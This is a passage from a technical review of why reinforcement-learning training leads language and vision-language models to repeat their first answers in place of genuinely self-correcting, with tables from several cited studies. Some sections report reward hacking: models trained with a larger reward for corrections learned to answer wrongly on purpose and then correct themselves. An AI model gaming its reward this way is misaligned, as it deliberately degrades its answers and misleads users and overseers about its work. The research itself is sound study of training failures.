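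Repetition could still prevent this improvement. A model learns to revise well from rollouts in which it revises, and those become rarer as it repeats its first answer more often. Repetition is then at or near a local optimum, so small changes to the policy earn little or no extra reward, even though a very different policy would earn more.

Suppose a policy repeats its answer in 50% of rollouts, revises carelessly in 49% and revises skilfully in 1%. Suppose also that the net gain is 0 for repetition, −0.10 for careless revision and +0.10 for skilful revision. The average is then about −0.05, so repetition is about 0.05 better than average and skilful revision about 0.15 better. In a simple model of training, the push towards each behaviour is its advantage over the average multiplied by its current probability. Repetition therefore gets a push about 16 times as strong as skilful revision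 does, only because it is more common. With 16 rollouts per question, only about 15% of groups would contain any skilful revision.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In a simplified setting with one prompt and a fixed list of outputs, training can concentrate on a likely output of middling quality and stay near it arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough. They don't discuss self-correction, but repeating the first answer fits the description of a likely, middling output.

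They found a similar effect in a real language model, which they trained to meet two requirements in each response. When one requirement was much easier at the start of training, giving half the reward for meeting just one could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for meeting both could teach it both. When the requirements were about equally easy, both reward schemes tended to work.

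The same theory implies that an inaccurate reward sometimes helps. If the reward undervalues the middling output, training is less likely to get stuck producing it. A judge that scored repeated answers too low might therefore help a policy learn to revise, provided that good revisions appeared often enough to reinforce. Rad and colleagues point out that this kind of training can't create good revisions if the policy never produces any.

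Ding and colleagues report that a VLM trained with ordinary reinforcement learning settled into keeping its first response. This fits the incentive argument, but it doesn't show that the incentive caused the behavior.

### What "best" means here

In this argument, calling repetition "rational" means only that it earns the most reward. The policy needn't calculate anything or intend to avoid risk.

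The most rewarded behaviour also needn't be truthful or useful. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model that confidently repeats a mistake gets the same reward as one that admits it is unsure. A user who asked for a second look would probably prefer to be told that the model is unsure.

Repetition also makes the second answer less informative. When Llama-3.1-70B reconsidered its BoolQ answers, about 92.4% of those it kept were right, compared with 89.3% of all its first answers, so keeping an answer was mild evidence that it was right. If the same model learned to repeat every answer, the answers it kept would be right 89.3% of the time, and users would be wrong to treat repetition as confirmation.

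## Do trained models repeat themselves for this reason?

Trained models probably repeat themselves partly for this reason. Several research groups have trained models to answer twice and found that the second answer came to repeat the first. In the best-known case, revising made the model much less accurate before training began, as the incentive argument requires. But models also repeat themselves when nobody has rewarded their second answers, and one model that had mostly stopped changing its answers still became more accurate through the changes it did make.

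### Two-turn training on maths problems

Kumar and colleagues reported the collapse in 2024 in Gemini 1.5 Flash, using MATH, a set of competition problems. Before any training, asking the model to revise lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. Revision changed wrong answers to right ones on 4.6% of all the problems and right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%, so R was about 10%, H was about 30%, and the break-even accuracy was about 24%. The model's initial accuracy was more than twice that. Over 1,000 attempts, revising would gain 46 rewards and lose 158 compared with repeating the first answer.

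They then trained Gemini with ordinary two-turn reinforcement learning. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the updates applied only to the second answer, so they expected the second answers to become more accurate than the first. Both improved, the first probably because the same weights produce both, but the second answers ended up no more accurate than the first. The model soon learned to leave its answer unchanged much of the time. This still helped, because revising had lowered its accuracy by 11 points before training.

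*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports the same thing in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Ordinary two-turn training sharply reduced the model's answer-change ratio, the share of questions on which its second answer differs from its first.

Their accuracy figures, averaged over 32 samples per problem on a 500-problem MATH test, complicate the picture:

| Model | Training | First answer | Second answer | Net gain |
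|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 53.2 | 52.4 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | One answer | 61.6 | 62.4 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Two answers | 62.1 | 64.0 | +1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 28.7 | 26.6 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | One answer | 32.4 | 32.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Two answers | 33.3 | 35.4 | +2.1 |

Jiang, Xiong and colleagues describe the two-answer Qwen run as a severe collapse, yet its second answers were 1.9 points more accurate than its first. A model can change few answers and still gain if it changes the right ones. For instance, changing 5 answers in 100 adds 2 points if three go from wrong to right, one goes from right to wrong and one stays wrong. A model that can recognise some of its doubtful answers and repeats the rest should behave this way.

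The answer-change ratio can also fall without any copying. If training makes a model more accurate, it will agree with itself more often even when it ignores its first answer and solves the problem again. If it solves a problem 50% of the time, two fresh attempts will both be right 25% of the time. If it solves the problem 90% of the time, that rises to 81%. To find out how much of the agreement is copying, researchers could also have the trained model answer again without seeing its first answer, as Tao and colleagues did with untrained models.

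### The same pattern in vision-language models

Ding and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a released VLM already trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. They let it finish its answer, appended "Wait" and had it continue. Its accuracy rose from 79.8% to 79.9%, with 0.3% of answers going from wrong to right and 0.2% from right to wrong. The starting accuracy matches this model's score on MathVista, which has 1,000 questions, so it probably corrected three answers and made two wrong. Appending "Alternatively" instead made three correct answers wrong and corrected none.

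Using a prompt that encouraged self-correction during training hardly helped. Fewer than 1% of the model's rollouts contained a successful correction.

They also trained a sibling model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, with a reward that depended only on whether the second solution was right. A cold start had already taught it to write two full solutions in one output. The first and second solutions were almost equally accurate throughout the run, including in its first iterations, so the model never had much ability to correct itself that this training could have removed. Repairs and losses could have canceled out and left the accuracies equal, but both were so rare in the "Wait" test that this seems unlikely.

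Wang and colleagues varied the reward for each outcome while training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO. In one run, the reward was higher for correcting a wrong answer than for keeping a right one. The accuracy of the first answers collapsed because the model learned to answer wrongly at first and then correct itself for the higher reward. In another run, the reward was higher for keeping a right answer, and the second answers barely improved on the first. Ding and colleagues also saw deliberate errors in first answers after about 200 training steps, with a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.75 for keeping a right one.

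In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave both outcomes the same reward but kept the rest of their training method. Revision then lowered average accuracy across eight benchmarks from 55.1% to 53.8%. They write that this model learned a tendency to keep its first answer because keeping an answer is simpler. It must still have changed some answers, since its accuracy fell. But revision had lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 5.2 points, so training with equal rewards removed about three-quarters of that loss.

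### Four possible causes

At least four things could produce this behaviour, and they lead to different predictions:

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Revising loses reward on average | Repetition spreads when revising starts out harmful, and revision survives where it helps |
| Correcting and repeating earn the same on the training problems | Repetition can take over even if revising helps, and a small difference in reward can tip the balance |
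| Successful corrections are too rare | More examples of correction bring more revision, even if each outcome earns the same as before |
| The model copies its earlier text | Models repeat themselves with no reward for second answers, even after someone tells them the answer is wrong |

The causes can work together. For example, copying might make repetition common at the start, and the reward might then make it more common.

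### Does revising have to be harmful first?

Before training, Gemini's score dropped sharply when it revised its answers, which fits the incentive argument well. Qwen2.5-1.5B fits less neatly, because its answers stopped changing even though revising had lowered its score by only 0.8 points before training. The model may have learned to revise only its doubtful answers, which would fit the 1.9-point gain at the end of training.

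A better test would start with a model whose revisions already help, then train it with a plain right-or-wrong reward. If expected loss drives repetition, this model should keep revising.

Kumar and colleagues came close to this in one comparison. They first trained Gemini to give better second answers while keeping its first answers close to the original model's, then trained both answers with a plain reward. The final model's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 62.6% when it revised its answers, so it hadn't collapsed.

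That result supports the incentive argument, but the first stage of training had also made successful corrections more common. The model may have kept revising because it had more good corrections to learn from. The gain is also small, at 13 problems out of 500.

### A tie on the training problems

Kumar and colleagues explain the collapse differently. A model can earn the highest reward on its training problems either by learning to correct its mistakes or by learning to get those problems right the first time and then repeating its answers. Nothing in the reward makes a large model learn one strategy instead of the other, but only the first helps with new problems, where the model's first answers will still often be wrong. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a known difficulty in meta-learning, where a model is supposed to learn from a few examples of each new task but can instead learn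 to predict the answers to its training tasks directly.

Correcting and repeating earn equal reward only when the model has few wrong answers left to correct, so the tie probably explains the end of training better than the beginning. While a model still gets many training problems wrong, a policy that reliably corrected those answers would earn more reward than one that repeated them. And in the run that collapsed, the updates applied only to the second answer, so nothing directly rewarded the model for improving its first one. The tie could still explain why further training doesn't bring revision back once the model has learned the training problems.

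The fixed-reward runs by Wang and colleagues show that changing the reward for each outcome can drastically change a model's behaviour, and why a larger reward for corrections can go wrong. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for keeping a right answer and 1.5 for correcting a wrong one. With the rough rates estimated earlier for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this raises the break-even accuracy from about 29% to about 38%. The model's first answers were 55% right, so revising all of them in good faith would still reduce its reward. But if the model can solve a problem, it can get 1.5 by first writing a wrong answer and then correcting it.

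This is good evidence that training responds to differences in reward between two routes to the same right answer. It doesn't show that equal rewards lead to repetition, because the two routes had different rewards in both of those runs. In the test with equal rewards, the model moved most of the way to repetition, but revising had also been causing a loss at the start, so either the equal rewards or that loss could explain the change.

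### Too few corrections to learn from

The rate of successful corrections was 4.6% in Gemini's untrained output, about 15 times the 0.3% rate in the "Wait" test on Qwen3-VL. If every question were equally likely to produce one, a group of eight rollouts would contain at least one successful correction about 31% of the time at Gemini's rate and about 2% of the time at Qwen3-VL's. Scarcity is therefore a plausible reason why a VLM fails to learn revision. It is a less likely reason why Gemini's collapse began, though corrections would also have become scarce in Gemini's output as repetition spread.

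Ding and colleagues tested this by building the missing examples, joining a wrong first solution from one rollout to a right second solution from another. A model trained this way averaged 71.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4% without the joined examples. When they joined solutions at random, the average was 68.6%, so most of the benefit came from choosing which solutions to join.

The chosen examples contained more corrections, but they also had a more even mix of rewarded and unrewarded attempts, which can by itself make training more stable. The benchmark averages measure the model's accuracy, not how often it revised its answers. The comparison supports the scarcity of corrections as a cause, but it doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the more even mix.

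*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a failure that is also consistent with this explanation. The researchers used GRPO to train models that reasoned poorly in Korean, then gave them wrong solutions to 100 problems from GSM8K and 100 from MATH. The training had not taught the models to correct themselves in Korean or improved their Korean reasoning.

### Repetition without a reward

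Some models stop changing their answers after supervised fine-tuning alone. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own output in two ways. The first, called STaR, keeps only the attempts in which revision fixed a wrong answer and trains the model to imitate them. The second, Pair-SFT, joins a wrong solution to a right one for the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. These are the results on MATH, with R and H worked out from the published shares of all problems:

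| Fine-tuning examples | First answer | Second answer | R | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 10 | 30 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12 | 35 |
| STaR, plus right-to-right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 6 | 4 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11 | 7 |
| Pair-SFT, plus right-to-right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

After the last kind of fine-tuning, no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This fine-tuning used no reward, so reinforcement learning isn't necessary for a collapse. But the examples themselves encouraged repetition, because the final answer appears twice in a right-to-right example and a model can predict the second from the first. In the STaR results, imitating only successful corrections caused the opposite problem, making the model even more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one.

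During Pair-SFT, the model also got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's mistakes but worse at correcting its own. This mismatch can't explain why the model stopped changing its answers in two-turn reinforcement learning, which uses the model's current mistakes.

Reinforcement learning on single answers can also make a model repeat itself. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested models trained this way by telling them to try again after a wrong answer. In nearly 70% of cases where a model failed a question five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer each time. Training had never scored a second attempt, and repeating a wrong answer wouldn't have been rewarded anyway. For one model with 32 billion parameters, a measure of how many of its answers were distinct fell from 78.0% to 65.7% after training. This kind of training seems to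 make a model's answers less varied in general, which would make it revise less as a side effect.

Single-answer training also removes much of the accuracy loss from revising. It cut Gemini's loss on MATH from 11.2 points to 2.4. In tests by Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, it turned Qwen's small loss into a small gain and brought Llama's loss to zero. This training doesn't reward the second answer, so part of what looks like a response to the two-turn reward may come simply from training the model to solve problems.

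### Copying from the conversation

A model may also repeat an answer because the text is already in its context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) using simulated office tools. Adding a faulty tool call and its error message to the transcript raised the probability of that same call, among four possible calls, from 6% to 54%.

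To test whether the models were copying the call or failing to understand the error message, he replaced the message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had succeeded. Across the tool tests and a second set of tests on program repair, the presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the increase, while the error message had little effect. Telling the models not to repeat a failed call didn't help. Within a model family, the larger version copied less.

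These faulty calls were altered versions of correct ones, and the models would rarely have written them. That turned out to matter a great deal. In a follow-up on Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello, Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, sorted failed moves by how likely the model had been to play them:

| Probability before the attempt | Model's top choice before | Model's top choice after |
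|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% |
| Above 30% | 91% | 38% |

The columns show how often the model would write the failed move if it always took its most probable next token. Recording a move made the model more likely to write it if the model would not otherwise have played it, but less likely if the model already favoured it. A model reviewing its own answer is usually in the second situation, because the answer was a likely choice when the model wrote it. The first study therefore probably overstates how much copying contributes to ordinary self-correction. Even so, the models would have repeated 38% of their favoured moves after a message that the move had failed.

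Gumaan also followed one model, OLMo 2 1B, through its stages of training. The model already tended to copy failed moves before any fine-tuning. Training on people's or models' preferences between responses removed most of this tendency, and a later round of reinforcement learning with checked rewards made almost no difference. This suggests that a checked reward doesn't automatically strengthen copying, but that round didn't train the model to revise its answers, so the result doesn't show what two-turn training would do.

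Longer conversations may make copying worse. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that models repeat the same mistake more often as the chat history grows, and that they consider fewer alternative answers.

### Missing errors in its own text

Tsui compared how 14 models responded to the same mistake, such as a claim that 1 + 1 is 3, when it appeared in the user's message and when it appeared in the model's own response. On average, the models reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the mistake was in their own response. Tsui calls this drop the "self-correction blind spot".

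He traces this to the examples used in fine-tuning. In several popular datasets, at least half of the responses contain no correction markers such as "Wait" or "However". When he fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that did contain corrections, the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. This suggests that scarcity plays a role as well as copying, though here corrections are scarce in the fine-tuning data rather than in the rollouts.

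Appending "Wait" to the faulty text reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, but it did almost nothing for Qwen3-VL, probably because the mistakes were different. Tsui planted errors, many of them trivial, in the output of models without special training for long reasoning. Qwen3-VL, like DeepSeek-R1, had probably already caught its easier mistakes while reasoning.

Results on the models' own mistakes support this. When Tsui put errors that models had made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. At least a small share of repeated mistakes therefore occurs because models are less likely to correct their own text than a user's, but the 64.5% figure doesn't show how large that share is in normal use.

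Copying alone can't explain the collapse in Gemini. Before training, its first answer was also in the conversation, yet it changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones, so something about the training made it stop. Most likely, the model could already repeat answers easily, and two-turn training reinforced this because the usual alternative was a harmful revision. The scarcity of revisions seems more important in Qwen3-VL, where both harmful and helpful ones were rare from the start.

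### Checked and learned rewards

All the collapses described above in two-turn reinforcement learning happened with checked rewards. No collapse seems to have been documented with a learned reward, so the idea that a judge's mistakes affect repetition is still a prediction.

The closest evidence is a precaution in *ManimCode* (2026), which trains a model to revise programs that draw educational animations. The reward combines a check that the program runs with a reward model's judgement. Revisions nearly identical to the original earn zero "to discourage trivial changes". This rule shows that the researchers saw trivial revision as a risk, but not that their model collapsed into repetition.

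The rule may not remove the incentive to repeat, either. If the original program already runs, a revision that fails to run earns −1, so a near-copy that earns zero is still the better choice whenever a real revision is likely enough to break the program.

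## How much depends on the base model and the cold start?

A model's ability before reinforcement learning has opposing effects on revision. A stronger model should be better at finding and fixing any given mistake. But it makes fewer mistakes, the ones it still makes are probably harder for it to fix, and it has more right answers that revision could make wrong.

Developers can also change the starting point with a cold start, a short round of fine-tuning on worked examples before reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether a model needs one to learn self-correction, probably because they used base models with different abilities.

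### Do more accurate models fix fewer of their errors?

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, three text-only models attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Each model then rechecked the problems it had got wrong. The prompt asked it to verify its solution and correct any errors, but didn't reveal that the answer was wrong.

| Model | First-answer accuracy (%) | Errors | Errors fixed | R (%), with 95% interval | H that would cancel the repairs (%) |
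|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0 | 30 | 5 | 16.7 (6–35) | 1.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4 | 148 | 43 | 29.1 (22–37) | 12.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4 | 168 | 45 | 26.8 (20–34) | 13.6 |

DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three models, fixed the smallest share of its errors (5 of 30), which the paper calls the "accuracy-correction paradox". The evidence for it is thin. At the other two models' combined rate of 28%, DeepSeek would have fixed about 8 errors on average, and 5 or fewer about 12% of the time by chance. Claude was also more accurate than GPT-3.5 but fixed a slightly larger share of its errors, which is the opposite of what the paradox predicts. The three models are fairly old and come from different developers, so they differ in much more than accuracy.

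The last column is more reliable because it is calculated from the published counts. Nobody asked the models to recheck their right answers, so their harm rates are unknown. But DeepSeek had 470 right answers, and spoiling just five of them would have cancelled its repairs. Even if it had fixed eight errors, a harm rate of only 1.7% would have cancelled the gain. GPT-3.5 could have spoiled more than one in eight of its right answers without a net loss.

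The paper attributes this to stronger models making "deeper" errors. A model can easily fix an arithmetic slip on a second look, but if it misunderstood the problem, it will probably misunderstand it again. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The explanation is plausible, but each model classified its own errors, and Claude recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong. DeepSeek's shares for the three error types (44%, 33% and 22%) also don't fit a total of 30 errors. They fit 4, 3 and 2 out of 9, so the breakdown may rest on very few cases.

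Claude fixed 29% of its errors even though it recognised few of them. It probably reached many of the corrected answers by solving the problem again, without finding the mistake.

### Larger and smaller versions of the same model

Tang, Zhang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they tested two generations of Qwen models at two sizes each. The models revised their chart-drawing code after seeing the result. The last three columns cover only charts whose code ran both times, which excludes the easy gain from fixing a crash.

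| Model | First-draft score, all charts | Charts improved (%) | Charts made worse (%) | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 56.2 | 8.1 | 13.9 | −0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 72.3 | 15.9 | 14.5 | +0.22 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 65.1 | 6.0 | 14.5 | −1.03 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 80.9 | 13.4 | 13.5 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 81.8 | 22.4 | 12.0 | +0.85 |

In both generations, the larger model wrote better first drafts but still improved about twice as many charts as the smaller one. The two made about the same number of charts worse. Stronger models therefore don't always fix less. But the charts had graded scores, so a good first draft still left room for improvement. When answers are simply right or wrong, a strong model has only its hardest problems left to fix.

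The VISCO benchmark gave every model the same set of faulty answers, and the stronger VLMs again made much better corrections from their own critiques. The most likely explanation is that stronger models are better at fixing a given error but lose some or all of this advantage when they have to fix their own errors.

A very small model may be unable to judge its own work. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-1.5B judge its own solutions to short Python problems. Their published counts imply that it accepted about 91% of its right programs and 88% of its wrong ones, so its approval barely distinguished right programs from wrong ones. GPT-4.1, judging the small model's programs, accepted 80% of the right ones and 34% of the wrong ones.

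### When a small model copies its first answer

Cho and colleagues also tried to train small models with the first stage of Kumar and colleagues' method, which rewards the second answer while a strong KL penalty keeps the first close to the base model's. This stage had worked for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the penalty on the first answer grew out of control and the reward fell to zero. This failure differs from collapse to repetition, in which the model can still earn plenty of reward.

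They attribute this to the small model hardly ever revising. When the second answer was wrong, its text was almost identical to the first answer in 93% of cases for Qwen, compared with 32% for Gemini. If the two answers are nearly identical, an update that changes the second tends to change the first as well. The reward then pushes the model to change while the penalty pushes it to stay the same.

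To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen on pairs made of its own first answer and a second answer from Gemini, so that it learned to write two different programs. After this fine-tuning, training with the same penalty no longer collapsed. Removing the penalty from the original model's training also prevented the collapse.

Both results fit the explanation, but the fine-tuning changed more than the amount of copying. Cho and colleagues deliberately overfitted the model to MBPP, the set of Python problems used in training, so it probably also earned rewards more often from the start. The penalty also can't fully explain the collapse, because Llama-3.2-1B collapsed even without it, leaving its answer unchanged in 99% of the cases they measured. Cho and colleagues suspect that this model succeeded too rarely to learn from a reward that only distinguishes passing every test from failing.

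### What a cold start supplies

A cold start can make up for some of these weaknesses. The simplest thing it teaches is a format, such as two complete solutions with a marker between them. It also makes revisions common enough for reinforcement learning to reward.

The fine-tuning must not make the model's output too uniform, however. Researchers measure variety by entropy, which for a single token is

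entropy = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible next token and the sum runs over all of them. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.17. A model with very low entropy writes nearly the same thing in every rollout, which leaves GRPO and similar algorithms little to learn from.

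Ding and colleagues compared two cold starts for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, each with 10,000 examples. For the first, they sampled four responses per question from the model itself and joined two of them. About 4,000 examples came from questions that the model had answered correctly all four times. For these, they placed the best response second. The other 6,000 came from questions with both right and wrong responses.

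The second cold start used the same questions and first responses, but a larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, wrote the second responses. It saw the correct answer and the first response, and was instructed to write a complete new solution without mentioning the earlier one.

Training the model on its own responses sharply lowered its entropy, and its accuracy then improved little during reinforcement learning. After the mixed cold start, entropy stayed close to that of a model with no cold start, and the accuracy reward rose higher than in either of the other runs. Ding and colleagues conclude that a cold start should teach the format without causing entropy to collapse.

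The comparison supports that advice but doesn't prove that entropy caused the difference. The larger model's solutions were probably better, and it had the answer key to work from. Either advantage could have helped later training even if entropy had been the same.

The mixed cold start may also give the first and second solutions different distributions, because a different model writes each. Such a difference made training collapse when Ding and colleagues joined solutions from different rollouts and let first and second solutions swap places.

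Fine-tuning alone raised the model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 62.2% to 63.4%, and the changes were uneven:

| Benchmark | Before the cold start | After it |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 76.9 | 77.3 |
| MathVerse | 52.6 | 58.7 |
| WeMath | 70.5 | 70.1 |
| HallusionBench | 58.8 | 62.0 |
| MMStar | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| MMMU | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| CharXiv | 45.1 | 48.3 |

Even this small gain may not have come from correction, since the model's first and second solutions were about equally accurate when reinforcement learning began. Imitating a larger model's solutions may instead have made the model better at some kinds of problems and worse at others.

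### Learning to revise without a cold start

Ding and colleagues call a cold start necessary for learning the format. Tang, Zhang and colleagues found that their chart-coding model could learn to correct itself without one, and that the wrong cold start could keep it from learning to do so.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B was fine-tuned in two steps. The first used 160,000 charts, each paired with the correct code, and raised the score of the model's first drafts from 56.2 to 79.1. But this training included only single answers, and afterward the model repeated its code in 81.5% of second turns, up from 10.9%.

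The second step used 7,000 two-turn conversations written by Qwen3-VL-235B. Tang, Zhang and colleagues kept only conversations in which the second chart scored at least 0.02 higher than the first, on a scale from 0 to 1. Repetition fell to 2.3%.

They then applied the same reinforcement learning to three versions of the model. The "average change" column again covers only charts that rendered in both turns:

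| Cold start | Code repeated before RL (%) | First-turn score after RL | Second-turn score after RL | Average change after RL | Code repeated after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 83.0 | 84.9 | +0.53 | 36.3 |
| Single answers only | 81.5 | 82.3 | 84.8 | +0.02 | 13.1 |
| Single answers, then conversations | 2.3 | 83.7 | 86.0 | +0.55 | 21.6 |

The version with no cold start learned to improve its charts about as well as the version with both steps, and its final score was only 1.1 points lower. Its reasoning before each revision was short and vague, while the other version described the differences between the two charts and listed what to change. The larger model's examples therefore helped somewhat, but the ability to correct didn't depend on them.

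The version trained only on single answers gained almost nothing on charts that already rendered, which Tang, Zhang and colleagues attribute to its being weak at multi-turn conversation. Yet after reinforcement learning, it repeated its code the least of the three versions. It had learned to change its code but not to improve a working chart, so most of its 2.5-point overall gain must have come from programs that had crashed. A low repetition rate is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to correct itself.

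Single-turn reinforcement learning had a similar effect when they used it before two-turn training. The model ended up repeating its code 58.4% of the time and improved working charts by only 0.03 points on average. They attribute this to reduced entropy, which fits Ding and colleagues' account of why a cold start can fail.

Differences between their tasks help reconcile the two papers. Ding and colleagues wanted the model to write two full solutions in a single output, separated by a marker it had never used. Tang, Zhang and colleagues used ordinary conversation turns, and their base model already changed its code about 89% of the time. Their model also saw its own chart or an error message before revising. It therefore had less to learn before it could make useful revisions, and more information to base them on.

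### Reflections written with the answer in view

*SRPO* (Wan, Dou and colleagues, 2025) used a cold start to teach a VLM to criticise its answer before revising it. The VLM first answered about 10,000 questions from three existing collections and got about 30% right. A larger model, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, was then given each answer along with the correct one, and wrote a reflection that fixed the mistakes or trimmed an answer that was right but wordy. The VLM learned to write its first answer, the reflection and the correct answer in sequence.

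They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without each stage of the method. These are its average accuracies on five sets of maths, science and general reasoning questions:

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.4 |
| Reflection fine-tuning only | 46.6 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 49.8 |
| Reflection-based reinforcement learning only | 51.2 |
| Both reflection stages | 53.5 |

The cold start added about 2 points whether or not reinforcement learning followed, while reinforcement learning added about 7. The model therefore didn't need the cold start to benefit from reinforcement learning. These are gains in final accuracy, so they don't show how much of either gain came from correcting a first answer.

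When the larger model writes a reflection with the correct answer in view, it can point confidently to a misread number because it knows what the result should be. The smaller model has to imitate that criticism without the answer, and it may not be able to read the number any better than before. It could learn to write convincing diagnoses of errors it can't detect. Ding and colleagues' mixed cold start carries some of the same risk because the larger model also had the correct answers, although its solutions didn't comment on the first attempt.

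Liu, Jiang and Khajavi (2025), in *LLaVA-SCo*, avoided reinforcement learning because of its cost. They added a correction turn to LLaVA-CoT, a VLM that reasons in fixed stages, and fine-tuned it on a large dataset with refined reasoning. The fine-tuned model outperformed its base model by 2.7%, and they report that revision consistently raised accuracy and made few right answers wrong. GPT-4o also rated the revised responses as better and more clearly structured.

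This shows that fine-tuning alone can produce a VLM that gains from revising. But the 2.7% is a difference between two differently trained models, so it includes any improvement in first answers from the new data. GPT-4o's preference for clearer writing also isn't evidence that the answers are better.

### More attempts, but not more success

Fine-tuning can make a model try to correct itself more often without making it better at doing so. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models tried separately from how well they succeeded. It used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity as it writes, to push text-only models off topic. For example, a model asked how to calculate a probability might start writing about body positions. Sometimes it would then write something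 like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and start again.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of responses, and about half of those restarts improved on the first attempt. The four smaller models each restarted in at most 1.2% of responses. The models differ in design and training as well as size, so McKenzie and colleagues don't attribute the gap to size alone.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples in which a response begins off topic, admits the mistake and answers properly. In these examples, they trained the model only on the correction, so that it wouldn't learn to wander off topic. Corrections made up between 10% and 90% of the training examples, depending on the run, and the rest were normal responses. Models trained on a higher proportion of corrections restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the response stayed about the same.

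Prompting had much the same effect. Telling the 70-billion-parameter model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised its restart rate to 31.7%, but still only about half of the restarts helped.

This result calls for caution, partly because the steering continued during the correction. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the larger model its own off-topic text with the steering switched off, about 95% of its corrections succeeded. Steering may therefore have also limited the fine-tuned model's success rate, regardless of what it had learned. They also tried only one fine-tuning recipe, and going off topic because of steering is quite different from misreading a chart.

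Cho and colleagues' results show a similar pattern with ordinary errors. These figures are for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 500 MBPP test problems, with R, H and the break-even accuracy worked out from the published shares:

| Version | First answer | Second answer | R | H | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 43.8 | 44.6 | 2 | 1 | 65 |
| Fine-tuned on one- and two-turn examples | 44.2 | 44.4 | 3 | 3 | 48 |
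| Separate fine-tuned corrector | 43.8 | 48.8 | 20 | 14 | 58 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.0 | 54.2 | 20 | 4 | 83 |

The separate corrector, a copy of the model trained only on corrections, repaired about eight times as many wrong answers as prompting did and spoiled about ten times as many right ones. Its accuracy rose because the first answers were well below the break-even point. Cho and colleagues' own reinforcement learning method matched the corrector's recovery rate with less than a third of its harm rate. (The rates for prompting come from only seven repairs and three losses, so its break-even accuracy is very rough.)

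If fine-tuning raises R and H by the same factor, a model that already loses accuracy when it revises will lose more. But fine-tuning doesn't always change both equally. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, training Gemini 1.5 Flash on pairs of wrong and right solutions made it change far fewer right answers to wrong ones, while its recovery rate barely changed.

A cold start helps most when the base model rarely produces a usable second answer. The model may be unfamiliar with the required format, may copy its first answer, or may have stopped revising after earlier training on single answers. A model that already revises its answers in conversation can do without a cold start, but it will be slightly less accurate.

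A cold start is much less reliable at teaching a model which answers to change and how to improve them. Tang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 7,000 conversations that all ended in a better chart. When the model then revised its own working charts, it made them worse by an average of 0.54 points, compared with 0.36 points before any fine-tuning. Its revisions began to help only after reinforcement learning with rewards based on the quality of the revised charts.

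## Can training make revision worth more than repetition?

Several methods have produced models whose second answers are more accurate than their first. The net gain is usually between 1 and 5 points, and much of the improvement often comes from leaving right answers alone rather than fixing wrong ones.

Any improvement in final accuracy splits into three parts: better first answers, more corrections and fewer harmful changes.

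### Paying for progress

Kumar and colleagues call their method SCoRe, for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning. It has two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a strong KL penalty keeps the first answers close to the original model's. The model maximises

second-answer reward − β × KL(first answers ‖ original model's first answers).

This keeps up a supply of ordinary mistakes to practise on, and the model can do little to raise its reward except improve its revisions. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

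bonus = α × (second reward − first reward).

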